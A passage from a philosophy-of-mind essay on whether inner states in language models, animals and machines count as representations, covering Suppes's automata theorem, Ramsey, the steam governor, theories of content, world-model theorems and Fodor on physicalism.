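In *Language Models are not Intelligence Models*, Roitblat defends a version of the second claim. He calls language models stimulus–response machines, in which the preceding text is the stimulus and the next token is the response. In his view, the model contains only statistical summaries of how the two go together. He thinks that behaviourism failed as a theory of the mind, and that language models lack intelligence for the same reason. If a context resembles those in which "Dutch" was the right word, he writes, a model will produce "Dutch" even if the painting is by the Italian painter Caravaggio.

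This correctly describes a model's inputs and outputs, but little of what happens in between. A model could not learn each association between a context and a token independently, although Roitblat holds that it must. Like the conversations in Block's imaginary table, the sensible contexts are far too numerous to store one by one, and most of the contexts in which people use the model were not in its training data. Roitblat allows that models compress their training data and so generalise to similar contexts. Which contexts count as similar for the model then depends on its internal organisation.

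Piantadosi, who is as hostile to Chomsky as anyone in this debate, argues that models do contain representations of structure. In his view, they infer hidden features of a sentence because this helps them to predict the next word. He compares training to a physicist who does not know whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of distance, and writes down an equation that covers both:

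F = α · (1/r) + (1 − α) · (1/r²)

If measurements show that α is close to 0, the square law is right, and if α is close to 1, the other law is. The physicist chooses between the two theories by fitting a number to the data. Piantadosi thinks that training does the same with billions of numbers, and that the trained model embodies a theory of language in a form linguists find hard to read. On his account, language models count against Chomsky's view of what is inborn, but also against the strict behaviourist's view that language needs no internal structure.

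### Futrell and Mahowald and their critics

Neither fluent text nor raw probabilities are enough to prove that a model has learned grammar. Futrell and Mahowald note that GPT-2 gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common. Researchers avoid this problem by comparing sentences that differ only in the point of grammar being tested, such as whether "are" or "is" follows "The keys to the cabinet". Even then, a model can give the grammatical sentence a higher probability without having learned the rule. A program that only counts short sequences of words does fairly well on parts of one standard set of such pairs.

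Futrell and Mahowald take the middle position that language models do not replace linguistic theory but are valuable for studying how grammar can be learned. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), their reply to commentators on their article, quotes Bolhuis and colleagues, who call the models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic and learn from strings of words, whereas human language has a hierarchical structure. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a system trained on strings need not represent only strings. Children learn from a stream of sound, and nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. This answer seems logically right to me, and researchers have also found evidence of hierarchical structure in models by examining and altering their internals.

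Experiments on how networks learn to form questions show that what a learner gets from its experience depends on how it learns as well as on the experience. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, a learner might move the first auxiliary verb to the front, which gives "Is the boy who smiling can swim?" The correct, hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, which gives "Can the boy who is smiling swim?" According to Futrell and Mahowald, McCoy and colleagues found in 2018 that networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule based on word order. In 2025 Ahuja and colleagues used the same data with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the hierarchical rule. These results support Chomsky's demand that psychologists study the learner, but not his view that the learner must be born with a grammar.

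Murphy and colleagues, who are also critics, say that models capture regularities in text without inferring grammar as people do. In one test, they tell a model that "glart" can mean an alien creature or the act of pleasing, then ask whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald answer that many people would also be confused by this, and that talking about grammar is a different skill from using it. Both points are fair, and Futrell and Mahowald concede that models sometimes analyse sentences wrongly and do not always generalise as people do.

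The linguist Philip Resnik has a more serious objection. He doubts that we can learn much from language models about how people process language, because two systems can behave alike and work quite differently inside. Pylyshyn made the same point about theories that have different rules but make identical predictions. Resnik's objection limits what anyone can infer about the human brain from a language model, but it does not help a strict behaviourist, because it concerns which inner processes people have.

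Engineers can keep a record of everything a language model has read, so they can compare its full history with its behaviour, which nobody can do with people. The simplest way to predict a word from that history is to count which words followed the last few words before. Programs that do this, called n-gram models, come close to a direct law from history to behaviour, but they fail when the relevant word is too far back. Chomsky had argued in 1957 that, under any statistical model, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse would be equally remote from English. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira trained a model that sorted words into 16 hidden classes as it learned, and it assigned the grammatical sentence about 200,000 times the probability of the reversed one. Chomsky was wrong about statistical models, but Pereira's model relied on an inner variable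 between the past text and the next word. A radical behaviourist can call that variable a summary of the model's history, but would still need it to predict what the model does with a new sentence.

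## When an internal state counts as a representation

Children learn to add two numbers column by column, from right to left. A machine that does the same reads two digits at each column and writes one. For 47 + 15, it reads 7 and 5 and writes 2, then reads 4 and 1 and writes 6. For 42 + 15, it reads 2 and 5 and writes 7, then reads 4 and 1 and writes 5. The second column is the same stimulus in both sums, but the machine responds differently because in the first sum it has a 1 to carry. The Stanford philosopher Patrick Suppes (1969), in *Stimulus-Response Theory of Finite Automata*, described such a machine with an internal state k that is 1 when there is something to carry and 0 when there isn't. If the digits in the column are m and n, then

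digit written = last digit of (k + m + n)

next k = 1 if k + m + n is more than 9, otherwise 0

### States as classes of histories

The machine may have read any of infinitely many series of columns before it reaches the present one. For everything it will do from now on, though, only one fact about that history matters, which is whether it left a carry. This gives a way to define a state without looking inside the machine:

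histories h₁ and h₂ are equivalent if and only if, for every series of further inputs, the machine responds in the same way after h₁ as after h₂

A state is then a class of equivalent histories, and the adding machine has two. In the late 1950s the mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved that, for a machine that sorts strings of symbols into acceptable and unacceptable ones, the smallest possible number of states is the number of classes. If there are infinitely many classes, no finite machine can do the sorting. The same reasoning applies to machines that write. If a machine had fewer states than there are classes, two histories from different classes would leave it in the same state, and it would respond identically to any further input. But histories belong to different classes only if some further input requires different responses. An adding machine with a single state would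 write the same digit for 4 and 1 in both sums.

A strict behaviourist can accept states of this kind, because they are defined only by past stimuli and future responses. "The machine is in state 1" is a useful summary of the machine's history, because no rule that looks back a fixed number of columns can replace it. In 99,999 + 1, for example, every column after the first adds up to 9 and passes the carry on, so the first column still affects the last digit written.

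Without the summary, it is also hard to predict the machine's behaviour if its history is unknown. Someone who arrives halfway through a sum and sees the machine write a 2 cannot predict the next digit, because 7 + 5 and 1 + 1 both produce a 2. Nelson (1975) argued in *Behaviorism, finite automata, and stimulus response theory* that we can describe exactly how some machines' states change and still be unable to predict their behaviour without the complete history or some indirect information about the present state.

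Histories from different classes must leave the machine in different physical states, or it could not go on to behave differently. But we can't infer from this what the physical difference is. It could be the position of a cogwheel, a voltage, or a complete record of every digit so far.

### Suppes's theorem

Suppes wanted to answer the linguists who had concluded from Chomsky's review that conditioning could not, even in principle, explain any essential part of language learning. His answer used finite automata, which are machines with a finite number of states and possible inputs. An automaton is connected if every other state can be reached from its starting state by some series of inputs. Suppes proved that for any connected finite automaton, some learner that obeys simple laws of conditioning will come to match it state for state, given enough training.

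His simplest example is a rat in a maze with a black or a white card at every junction. The experimenter reinforces these turns:

| Last turn | Card | Reinforced turn |
|---|---|---|
| left | black | left |
| left | white | right |
| right | black | right |
| right | white | left |

Black therefore means "turn the same way again" and white means "turn the other way". A rat that connected turns with cards alone would never settle on a consistent response, because the black card sometimes goes with left and sometimes with right. Suppes solved this by using the rat's last turn in place of the internal state. He treated the last turn and the present card together as one stimulus. There are four such pairs, and each always goes with the same turn.

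The proof needs several assumptions:

- When a pair occurs, the learner connects it to the reinforced response with some fixed probability above zero. Connections for other pairs do not change.
- After every response, the trainer reinforces the one that the automaton's table prescribes.
- Every stimulus has some chance of occurring on every trial, and a learner with no connection to go by guesses, with some chance of making each response.
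- One extra stimulus always returns the learner to the starting state, and the learner begins with no connections.

Under these conditions the learner never loses a correct connection. As long as one is missing, the chance of gaining another within the next few trials never falls below some fixed positive amount. Since there are finitely many pairs to learn, the learner will eventually master all of them with probability 1. Suppes reported that Diebold and Ebbesen had already trained two pigeons to behave like a two-state automaton for several hundred responses in a row, with errors well under 1%. The experimenters helped the pigeons by displaying a stimulus that marked the last response.

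This learning may take a very long time. The computer scientist Michael Arbib objected that a plan with eight components of four states each already has 4⁸, or 65,536, states, far too many for an animal to learn one connection at a time. Suppes (1969) replied in *Stimulus-Response Theory of Automata and TOTE Hierarchies*. He agreed that nobody could learn that many connections individually, but said that Arbib had not proved that any mental task requires so many. Column addition, for example, needs only two states. He added that a universal Turing machine, which can carry out any computation, needs only seven. This offers limited reassurance, because such a machine also has an unlimited tape to write on.

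Nelson objects to identifying states with responses. This identification works for the rat, whose state we can infer from its last turn, but fails for the adding machine, which may or may not have a carry after writing a 2. The learner would need an extra response to keep track of the carry. Suppes had noticed that most teachers ask for this response when they make beginners say the carry aloud. Older children stop saying it and still add correctly.

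Suppes himself thought the main limitation of his theorem was that it assumes a trainer who supplies the right response at every step. In *From Behaviorism to Neobehaviorism* (1975), he pointed out that teachers often say only "right" or "wrong" at the end. With his student William Rottmayer, he proved a weaker theorem for that case, in which the learner comes to give the same answers as the automaton but may reach them through different states. This learner makes a series of unobservable responses before it answers. Suppes wrote that whether to call them implicit responses or internal states is a matter of terminology. That is a large concession for a behaviourist, similar to the one Hull had made with his anticipatory goal response.

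So stimulus–response theorists can have internal states too, and their dispute with cognitive theorists must be about something more. Suppose that a child always forgets to carry after adding 7 and 5. If we describe her as adding, she makes a mistake. But we can also describe her as a finite automaton that does exactly what she does and whose states summarise her history perfectly. Under that description she makes no mistakes, because the states are defined by what she actually goes on to do. A representation must be capable of being wrong, so a state defined only as a class of histories is not yet a representation.

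### Ramsey's job description

Cognitive scientists often call a state a representation because it responds to something in the world and affects behaviour. Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, thinks this standard is far too low. In his first chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, he complains that "representation" increasingly means little more than an inner or causally relevant state. This usage makes it almost impossible to imagine a purely mechanical theory of the mind without representations, although such a theory ought to be a serious rival to representational ones.

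William Ramsey's job-description challenge requires anyone who posits a representation to explain how a physical state serves as one, in a role like that of ordinary representations such as maps and signs. Without that explanation, the label may be wrong. For example, a biologist might posit a "pump" in a cell but say that it only absorbs a chemical, which would make it a sponge.

Ramsey thinks that detectors fail the challenge. A detector, which he calls a "receptor", is a state that reliably responds to some condition and passes on the effect. The firing pin of a gun reliably moves when someone pulls the trigger, and the gunsmith put it there for that purpose, but it does not represent the trigger. Ramsey would describe most of the "representations" in neuroscience and neural networks as relays like the firing pin. He concludes that these theories have moved closer to behaviourism than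 their authors realise, not that they are false.

Maps count as representations. If a rat finds its way with an inner model of the maze, parts of the model have to stand in for parts of the maze, or the rat could not use it to solve the problem. Being used matters as much as having the right shape. Driftwood on an empty beach that happened to trace the route to a nearby lake would not be a map until someone followed it.

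In *Metaphor and Truth*, a behaviourist's review of the book, Tonneau (2011) doubts that even internal maps count as representations under this argument, because a person reads a paper map but no one reads the map inside a rat. Ramsey replies that the internal map needs no reader, provided that the rat's brain exploits the match between map and maze to solve the problem. Tonneau also notes that by this standard Hull posited representations in 1930, when he wrote that an animal acquires an "intimate functional copy" of a sequence of events. Ramsey denies this, but Tonneau seems to be right, because the copy keeps the order of the events and guides what the animal does.

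### The steam-engine governor

The philosopher Timothy van Gelder argued in 1995 that a system can control something precisely without representing it. His example was the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep their speed steady. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

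One might think that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine. If the spindle turns at a steady rate Ω, the arms settle at an angle θ from the vertical given by

cos θ = g / (l Ω²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is the length of an arm. Arms half a metre long settle at about 38 degrees when the spindle turns at 5 radians per second (48 turns a minute) and at about 57 degrees when it turns at 6. The philosopher William Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, took this view and answered van Gelder's objections one by one.

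Van Gelder first argued that engineers explain the governor without mentioning representations. Bechtel replied that they don't need the word. The flywheel's speed cannot move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into something that could, and anyone who explains the governor has to say so. Van Gelder also argued that mere correlation is not representation. Bechtel agreed, but pointed out that here the valve uses the correlation.

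Van Gelder then denied that the angle of the governor's arms properly correlates with the spindle's speed, because the arms lag behind. If the spindle jumps from 5 to 6 radians per second, the arms stay for a moment at 38 degrees, the angle for the old speed. Bechtel thought this only makes them briefly wrong. Van Gelder's last and, he thought, deepest objection was that angle and speed continuously determine each other, and that this relationship is too subtle to describe as one thing standing for another. Bechtel saw no reason why a thing cannot stand in for something it also affects.

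Bechtel answers every objection, but his answers rely on a standard that Ramsey rejects. Ramsey does not think being a detector is enough to make something a representation, and the governor's arms are a good example of a detector. Tonneau suspects that van Gelder and Bechtel simply meant different things by "representation". Both expect the engine to behave in the same way. The equations of motion already predict how long the arms will lag behind a change in speed, so calling their angle a misrepresentation of the speed adds no prediction.

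### What a state is about

A theory of content has to explain what a state represents and when the state is wrong. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues found cells in the frog's eye that fire faster when a small, blob-like shape moves across their part of the visual field. Frogs snap at these shapes, which are usually insects. If someone flicks a dark pellet past a frog and the frog snaps at it, most people would say the frog has mistaken the pellet for an insect.

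On an indicator theory, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer correlates with the temperature. The frog's cells fire as reliably for pellets as for flies. They therefore indicate a small moving thing, and a pellet is one, so on this theory the frog makes no mistake when it responds to a pellet. More generally, anything that regularly triggers a state becomes part of what the state indicates, so the theory allows for little misrepresentation.

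Fred Dretske, who developed the indicator theory, appealed to function to explain how a state can misrepresent. On a teleological theory, a state represents what natural selection or learning has given it the function of indicating. Frogs have cells that exist because their firing helped earlier frogs catch insects, so the cells misfire when they respond to a pellet. Ruth Millikan went further and dropped the requirement that a representation be reliable. Bechtel illustrates her view with a radiation-leak alarm that has only ever given false alarms, because there has never been a leak. Its alarms still represent leaks because the people who rely on it use them that way.

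The teleological theory gives the right result for the pellet, that the frog is wrong, only if the cells' function is to detect insects or food rather than small moving things. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly all small moving things were insects, and nearly all of those were food, so selection would have favoured the same cells whichever way we describe their function. Millikan's emphasis on use favours food, because snapping benefited frogs only when it caught food. Frances Egan avoids the choice by treating such contents as a gloss that scientists add for their own purposes.

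On this theory, the function of a state depends on the consequences of similar states in the past. Skinner explained why a pigeon raises its head in the same way, by the consequences of its having done so before. He would presumably have asked what calling the state a representation adds to this history of consequences.

A structural theory looks for a match between the parts of the representation and the parts of the thing represented. If f assigns a place in the maze to each element of the rat's inner map, then

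a is next to b in the map if and only if f(a) is next to f(b) in the maze

and likewise for any other relations that matter. A single cell in the frog's eye has no parts that could match anything in this way. The whole array does, because neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring directions. So the array represents where the moving thing is, and since the pellet really was there, the frog was right about that. Whether it was food is not something this match can represent. The array also shows that Ramsey's contrast between detectors and maps is less sharp than it looks, since many detectors in the right arrangement can form a map.

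Structural theories do better with the rat. If someone moves a wall overnight, the map no longer fits the maze and the rat takes a wrong route. But a match alone cannot explain why this is an error, because the map still matches the old maze and perhaps one in another laboratory. Ramsey's solution is that the map represents the maze the rat is trying to get through. How the rat uses the map then determines which maze it represents, and how well it matches that maze determines its accuracy. This seems the most promising of the three accounts, though it borrows the idea of use from the teleological theory and may share some of its vagueness.

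### Hutto and Myin's denial

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think that none of these theories explains content. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) they argued roughly as follows:

1. A state has content only if there are conditions under which it is true or accurate.
2. Covariation does not supply such conditions. The rings of a tree vary with its age, but nothing in the tree is true or false.
3. Biological function does not supply them either. A heart that stops pumping has failed, but it has not misrepresented anything.
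4. So covariation and function do not add up to content.

They concluded that basic minds, such as those of frogs and human infants, respond to things in the world without representing them as being one way or another. They thought the same was true of much of what adults do when they catch a ball or walk through a crowd. In their view, representational content arises only with language and other shared practices in which people can correct one another.

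The fourth step does not follow from the other three, because two things can have an effect together that neither has alone. A heart has a function, but it is not supposed to match anything. If a state's function is to match the position of a wall, it fails by not matching, which looks very much like inaccuracy. In a related reply in 2015, Marcin Miłkowski said that theorists had long ago stopped relying on covariation alone, and that Hutto and Myin hold basic minds to a stricter standard than language. By that stricter standard, words would have no content either. Hutto and Myin can answer that speakers, unlike frogs, correct each other. But a child can learn from being corrected only if it already has some grasp of what the correction is about, so Hutto and Myin must explain how a mind without content could have that grasp.

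Hutto and Myin could also say that the structure in the rat's brain steers it through the maze without being accurate or inaccurate. It would be hard to refute that from a single wrong turn. But if the structure is a map, changing one part of it should change every route through the corresponding place, including routes the rat has never taken. We wouldn't expect this from a collection of separate habits. Hutto and Myin could accept such a result and still refuse to call the structure a representation, but the disagreement would then be mostly about the word.

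### What a capable agent's choices reveal

The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that intelligent machines can do without inner models, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, in a particular sense of "model".

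By a world model they mean an estimate of every transition probability, which is the chance P that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. An agent is anything that takes a goal and the history so far and chooses an action. The theorem assumes that:

- the environment has finitely many states, the agent can always see which one it is in, and it has at least two actions to choose from;
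- the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and do not change over time;
- some series of actions leads from any state to any other;
- the agent never chooses at random;
- for every goal with up to n steps, including either-or goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

For n greater than 1, the agent's choices then determine an estimate of each P with an error of at most

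√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event that happens half the time, the estimate is within 0.1 of the truth if the agent is perfect (δ = 0) at goals with up to 51 steps, and within 0.05 at 201 steps. An agent that is only half as successful as the best one at goals of 51 steps still gives an estimate within about 0.14. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the perfect agent's error at 51 steps could be 0.02, twice the probability itself, so an agent can be very capable and know little about rare events.

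The proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a stiff door opens on 60% of a robot's pushes. An investigator who does not know this figure gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press the left button and then have the door open at most 3 times in 10 pushes, or press the right button and then have it open more than 3 times. A good robot presses the right button. The investigator then repeats the test with higher numbers. At 5, the robot still presses the right button, because the door has a 63% chance of opening more than 5 times. At 6, it presses the left button, because the door has a 62% chance of opening at most 6 times. Because the robot switches at 6 out of 10, the investigator estimates the door's chance of opening at 0.6.

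An imperfect robot may choose the worse option when the two are almost equally likely, but it would exceed the limit on its failures if it did so when their probabilities were far apart. Longer series of pushes give finer estimates. The investigator never looks inside the robot and needs only the first button press each time. This procedure resembles the test Tolman and his colleagues used to define a rat's expectation, repeated for every action in every state.

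The theorem does not apply to agents whose goals concern only the next moment. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind need not have learned any of the probabilities. Its choice of action A over action B to reach a state immediately shows only that A is at least as likely to work. The chances could be 90% and 30%, or 2% and 1%. The questions about the door depend on what happens over many pushes, so nobody can pose them to such an agent.

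Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem beyond agents that observe their whole environment, and shows that agents need to be good only at goals that combine two subgoals for it to hold.

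This is strong evidence against Brooks if he meant that a capable agent can avoid learning how its world works. It is much weaker evidence about what is inside the agent. The model is in the agent's policy, its whole pattern of choices across goals and histories, and the proof shows that someone could calculate the model from those choices. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history, like the table of conversations in Block's machine, would also satisfy the theorem, and no particular entry would have to stand for the door. To find a vehicle, researchers have to examine the inside of the agent, for example with probes.

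A strict behaviourist could therefore accept the theorem and regard the world model as a compact description of what the agent would choose. The recovered model is also a poor candidate for a representation that could be wrong, because the theorem concerns agents whose success guarantees that the model is nearly right. It does not cover a rat that keeps running to where the food was yesterday. Richens and colleagues offer a variant for mistaken agents, which recovers the agent's own model of the world, whether true or false. But this variant assumes that the agent acts almost as well as possible by the standards of its own model, so it presupposes that the agent has one.

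## What physicalism requires of a theory of inner states

The physicalist constraint allows a theory to posit only inner states that the physical system in question could be in. Suppose a psychologist explains an hour of a woman's conversation by saying that she looks up each reply in a table like the one in Ned Block's imaginary machine. The theory fits everything she says in that hour, but it violates the constraint and is false, because no such table would fit inside her skull. Philosophers disagree about how strict the constraint is, and an argument by Hilary Putnam implies that on one natural reading it excludes almost nothing.

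### Fodor's two phases

In *Explanations in Psychology* (1965), Fodor divided the explanation of behaviour into two phases. In the first, psychologists posit internal states that would produce the animal's behaviour, given the present stimulus. They characterise these states functionally, by their causes and effects. Their only evidence for the states is that positing them is the simplest way to account for what the animal can do. Fodor compared this to an astronomer who finds that a star appears very active with a radio telescope but very dim with an ordinary one, and infers that it is bright and far away.

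Indefinitely many mechanisms could have states with the same causes and effects. A first-phase theory of a rat therefore implies only that the rat is one of many possible systems that would behave as it does. In the second phase, researchers examine the rat's nervous system to find out which mechanism it has.

Fodor's example was a car engine, in which something has to lift the valves at the right moment to let fuel into the cylinder. In most engines a camshaft does this by pushing on the parts next to the valves as it turns. An engineer could trace every movement of metal and never come across a part called a "valve lifter". Psychologists had likewise complained that one can follow a nerve impulse from the senses to the muscles and never come across a motive or a hope. Fodor agreed but thought this proved nothing. The camshaft lifts the valves, so an explanation of the engine that lists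 its parts and movements but leaves out the lifting is incomplete. An explanation that mentions only the lifting is also incomplete, because it leaves out how the valves get lifted.

The psychologist J. A. Deutsch thought that psychologists should stop after the first phase. He imagined a machine that learns through some lasting change inside it. The change could be the arm of a rotary switch coming to rest or a relay holding itself closed, and no experiment on the machine's behaviour would show which. Deutsch saw no reason for a psychologist to guess. Fodor replied that facts about the mechanism can refute a first-phase theory. If the nervous system cannot be in states with the causes and effects the theory describes, the theory is wrong, however well it predicts behaviour.

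The speed of neurons, for example, limits which theories can be true. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, and people can recognise a picture in a few hundred milliseconds, so Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard concluded in 1982 that the brain has time for only about a hundred steps in a row. A theory on which people recognise a face by comparing it with thousands of stored faces, one after another, is false if each comparison takes even one step. A theory on which the brain makes the comparisons at the same time could still be true, although both theories may predict the same answers.

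### Metal in the visual cortex

Fodor introduced the problem with an experiment on the theories of the Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler. Neisser (2002) explains in *Wolfgang Köhler* that Köhler believed what people see has the same structure as the activity in their brains. He thought this activity consisted of electric currents flowing through the tissue of the visual cortex, across many neurons at once. On his view, if someone sees one dot inside a ring and another outside it, the currents must have a corresponding arrangement.

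Köhler predicted from this that after people stare at one figure for a long time, the next figure they see should look slightly displaced or distorted. He reasoned that a current can change how well the material around it conducts, and that this change will divert later currents. Köhler and Hans Wallach found such after-effects. In 1949 Köhler and Richard Held placed electrodes on people's scalps, over the visual cortex, and recorded currents that changed direction in step with an object moving back and forth. Neither result proves that the currents produce perception, since the currents could be a by-product of whatever does.

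Karl Lashley, K. L. Chow and Josephine Semmes tested the theory more directly in 1951 by putting strips of gold foil and gold pins in the visual cortex of animals. (Fodor mentions a chimpanzee and later reviewers mention monkeys.) Gold conducts much better than brain tissue, so it should have diverted the currents and distorted what the animals saw. But the animals recognised shapes about as well as before, and Lashley's group concluded that such currents are "not an important factor in cerebral integration". *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche* (Berlucchi and Marzi, 2024) reports that Lashley had found the theory acceptable in principle, whereas Sperry, who had not, independently produced evidence against it.

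The experiment depends on the assumption that the gold disturbed the currents enough to matter. Hunt and MacIver (2026), in *A historical review of ephaptic field research*, dispute this, because the electric fields of neurons extend through the whole tissue and metal near the surface may leave most of them intact. They favour the view that electromagnetic fields are the basis of consciousness, but the experiments they cite are worth taking seriously. In slices of cortex, fields as weak as 0.5 volts per metre changed the activity of networks of neurons. Slow waves of activity crossed surgical cuts up to 0.4 millimetres wide, which no synapse could bridge.

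If these results are right, Lashley's group was too quick to dismiss electric fields in general. The results give little support to Köhler, though, because his theory requires fields whose structure matches what the animal sees. A wave that crosses a gap shows only that neurons can affect one another without synapses.

After 1951, a Gestalt psychologist could also say that by a "field" he meant any process in which each part of what we see influences every other part, whatever the process consists of. Fodor's constraint permits this functional theory as long as the nervous system could carry out such a process somehow. Neisser points out that networks which settle into a stable state, now common in cognitive science, are examples of what Köhler called physical Gestalten. The strips of gold foil are evidence against one mechanism, but they leave the functional theory largely unaffected, because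 a theory that specifies less about its inner states is harder to refute by looking at a brain.

### Four demands of increasing strength

Fodor's demand of 1965 was fairly weak. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, separated several stronger ones that philosophers and psychologists had tended to confuse. For the rat that expects food on the left, they come to this:

| Demand | What it requires |
|---|---|
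| Possible mechanism | The rat's brain could be in a state with the causes and effects that the theory gives to the expectation. |
| Token physicalism | Each particular expectation, such as this rat's on Tuesday morning, is a physical event. |
| Type physicalism | Expecting food is one kind of physical state, the same in everything that expects food. |
| Reduction by bridge laws | Expecting food corresponds, by a law of nature, to a kind of state that physics needs for its own laws, and the psychological laws follow from the physical ones. |

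Someone who believes in a nonphysical mind can accept the first demand, because a brain might be able to do what the theory describes without actually doing it. Token physicalism rules out a nonphysical mind. Type physicalism implies token physicalism, but the reverse does not hold. For example, every banknote is a physical object, but nothing in physics or chemistry distinguishes banknotes from other printed paper.

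Reduction needs more explanation. Let S₁ be "is hungry and expects food on the left" and S₂ "runs left". To reduce the psychological law that connects them, scientists would need physical kinds P₁ and P₂ such that

psychological law: S₁ → S₂

bridge laws: S₁ ↔ P₁ and S₂ ↔ P₂

physical law: P₁ → P₂

The psychological law then follows from the other three. In practice the reduction would go through neurology and chemistry on the way to physics. Fodor noted that the bridge laws must state identities if reduction is to support physicalism. If they only state that S₁ and P₁ always occur together, S₁ could still be a nonphysical event that accompanies P₁. Reduction is therefore stronger than type physicalism only if the bridge laws identify psychological kinds with physical ones.

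### Money and jade

Fodor accepted token physicalism and argued that nobody should demand reduction as well. His main example was Gresham's law in economics, which says roughly that bad money drives out good: if two coins have the same face value but one contains more silver, people spend the other one and keep the silver. The argument runs:

1. Gresham's law is about monetary exchanges.
2. Every monetary exchange is a physical event, but some involve strings of shell beads, some involve dollar bills and some involve signing a cheque.
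3. A physical description that covered them all would be a long list of unrelated alternatives joined by "or".
4. A bridge law would also have to cover every kind of money that people could use but never have.
5. It is hardly credible that such a list picks out a kind that appears in a law of physics.
6. So economics almost certainly does not reduce to physics, though everything it describes is physical.

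Fodor thought the same was true of psychology. He cited Lashley's view that the brain can reach the same psychological result by different neurological means. Fodor also expected that computers would one day satisfy psychological descriptions without having neurons. This is multiple realisation, in which physically different systems have the same functionally characterised state.

Fodor argued that a bridge law cannot contain the whole list "P₁ or P₂ or P₃", even if the list counts as a physical property, because lists of this kind do not make laws. For example, it is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and it is a law that friction causes heat. But it does not seem to be a law that sunlight-on-plants-or-friction causes carbohydrates-or-heat, even though the statement is true.

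Fodor's view also explains why psychological laws have exceptions when the laws of physics may have none. Suppose one of the brain states that can realise an expectation does not make a rat run, perhaps because the rat is short of oxygen. The psychological law then fails for this rat, while every physical law holds. The expectation might also go with one pattern of firing in one rat and a very different pattern in another. If neurology explains why both patterns make a hungry rat run left, that supports token physicalism as strongly as a single shared pattern would.

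In 1992 the philosopher Jaegwon Kim used multiple realisation to argue against Fodor. His example was jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If someone examines a thousand pieces of jade, finds that all are green, and then learns that all were jadeite, she has no reason to expect nephrite to be green. Observed cases of a law must give us reason to expect the same of unobserved cases, and "jade" fails this test because its two forms have too little in common. Kim argued that if the states that realise pain in people, octopuses and Martians are as different as Fodor thinks, "pain" fails the test too. Fodor could not reply that the mental kind is fit for laws and the list of physical states is not, Kim argued, because the two have exactly the same members. He concluded that there would be separate psychologies of humans and octopuses, each of which might reduce to the physiology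 of its own species.

Fodor answered in 1997 that people find out whether a law extends to new cases by examining those cases, and that many psychological laws do extend. He admitted that he could not explain why such different mechanisms behave alike.

Some evidence supports him. When rats, pigeons and people judge how long something lasts, their errors grow roughly in proportion to the duration, so an animal that typically misjudges a 10-second interval by 2 seconds will misjudge a 20-second interval by about 4. This law was found in rats and turned out to hold for pigeons, even though a pigeon's forebrain lacks the layered cortex of a mammal. But rats and pigeons have similar neurons and a common ancestor, so this is a modest test, and a machine might keep time very differently. Kim's argument is a good reason not to assume that a psychological law will hold for every system that fits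 a functional description, but it does not prove that such laws are impossible, since natural selection or an engineer can produce the same result in different materials.

### Why the rat doesn't notice that it is wrong

Even if every expectation is a brain event, its content may still have no effect on the muscles. Fodor took up this problem in *Methodological Solipsism* (1980), which Haugeland included in *Mind Design*. The paper proposes a formality condition, under which mental processes can respond only to a representation's form, roughly its shape or structure, and not to its meaning, truth or reference.

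He illustrated this with a program Terry Winograd wrote around 1970. It answered questions about a set of toy blocks and moved them on request, but the blocks did not exist. Winograd had set up the computer's memory as it would have been if they did, so everything the program "believed" was false, and this made no difference to how it ran. Similarly, a rat runs to where the food was yesterday because moving the food changes nothing in its brain.

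Content can still matter if differences in content go with differences in form. In the machine that adds column by column, one voltage might stand for a carry of 1 and another for 0. The circuits respond only to voltage, but they write the right digits because someone has built them so that the voltages match the carries. Fodor thought minds work this way too. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta but was horrified at the idea of marrying his mother, though they were the same woman. On Fodor's account, Oedipus had two representations of her, which had different effects because they differed in form.

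Content and form do not match perfectly. If Sam and Misha each think "I'm ill", both may go to bed. Their thoughts are about different people, and one may be true and the other false, but this does not affect what either of them does next. Fodor decided that a psychology of the causes of behaviour should count these as the same thought.

In 1983 Stephen Stich asked why psychologists should mention content at all. Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, describes Stich's proposal, the syntactic theory of the mind. Psychologists would assign each mental state an abstract structure, like a sentence in an unknown language, and use only these structures to describe how the states affect one another and connect with stimuli and behaviour. They would still refer to inner states, but would not say what those states represent.

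Fodor replied that Stich had confused laws with the mechanisms behind them. It is more or less a law that tall parents have tall children. The mechanism is genetic, and height does not appear in the description of how genes work, but the law is still about height. Similarly, the laws of psychology can be about content while the mechanisms respond to form.

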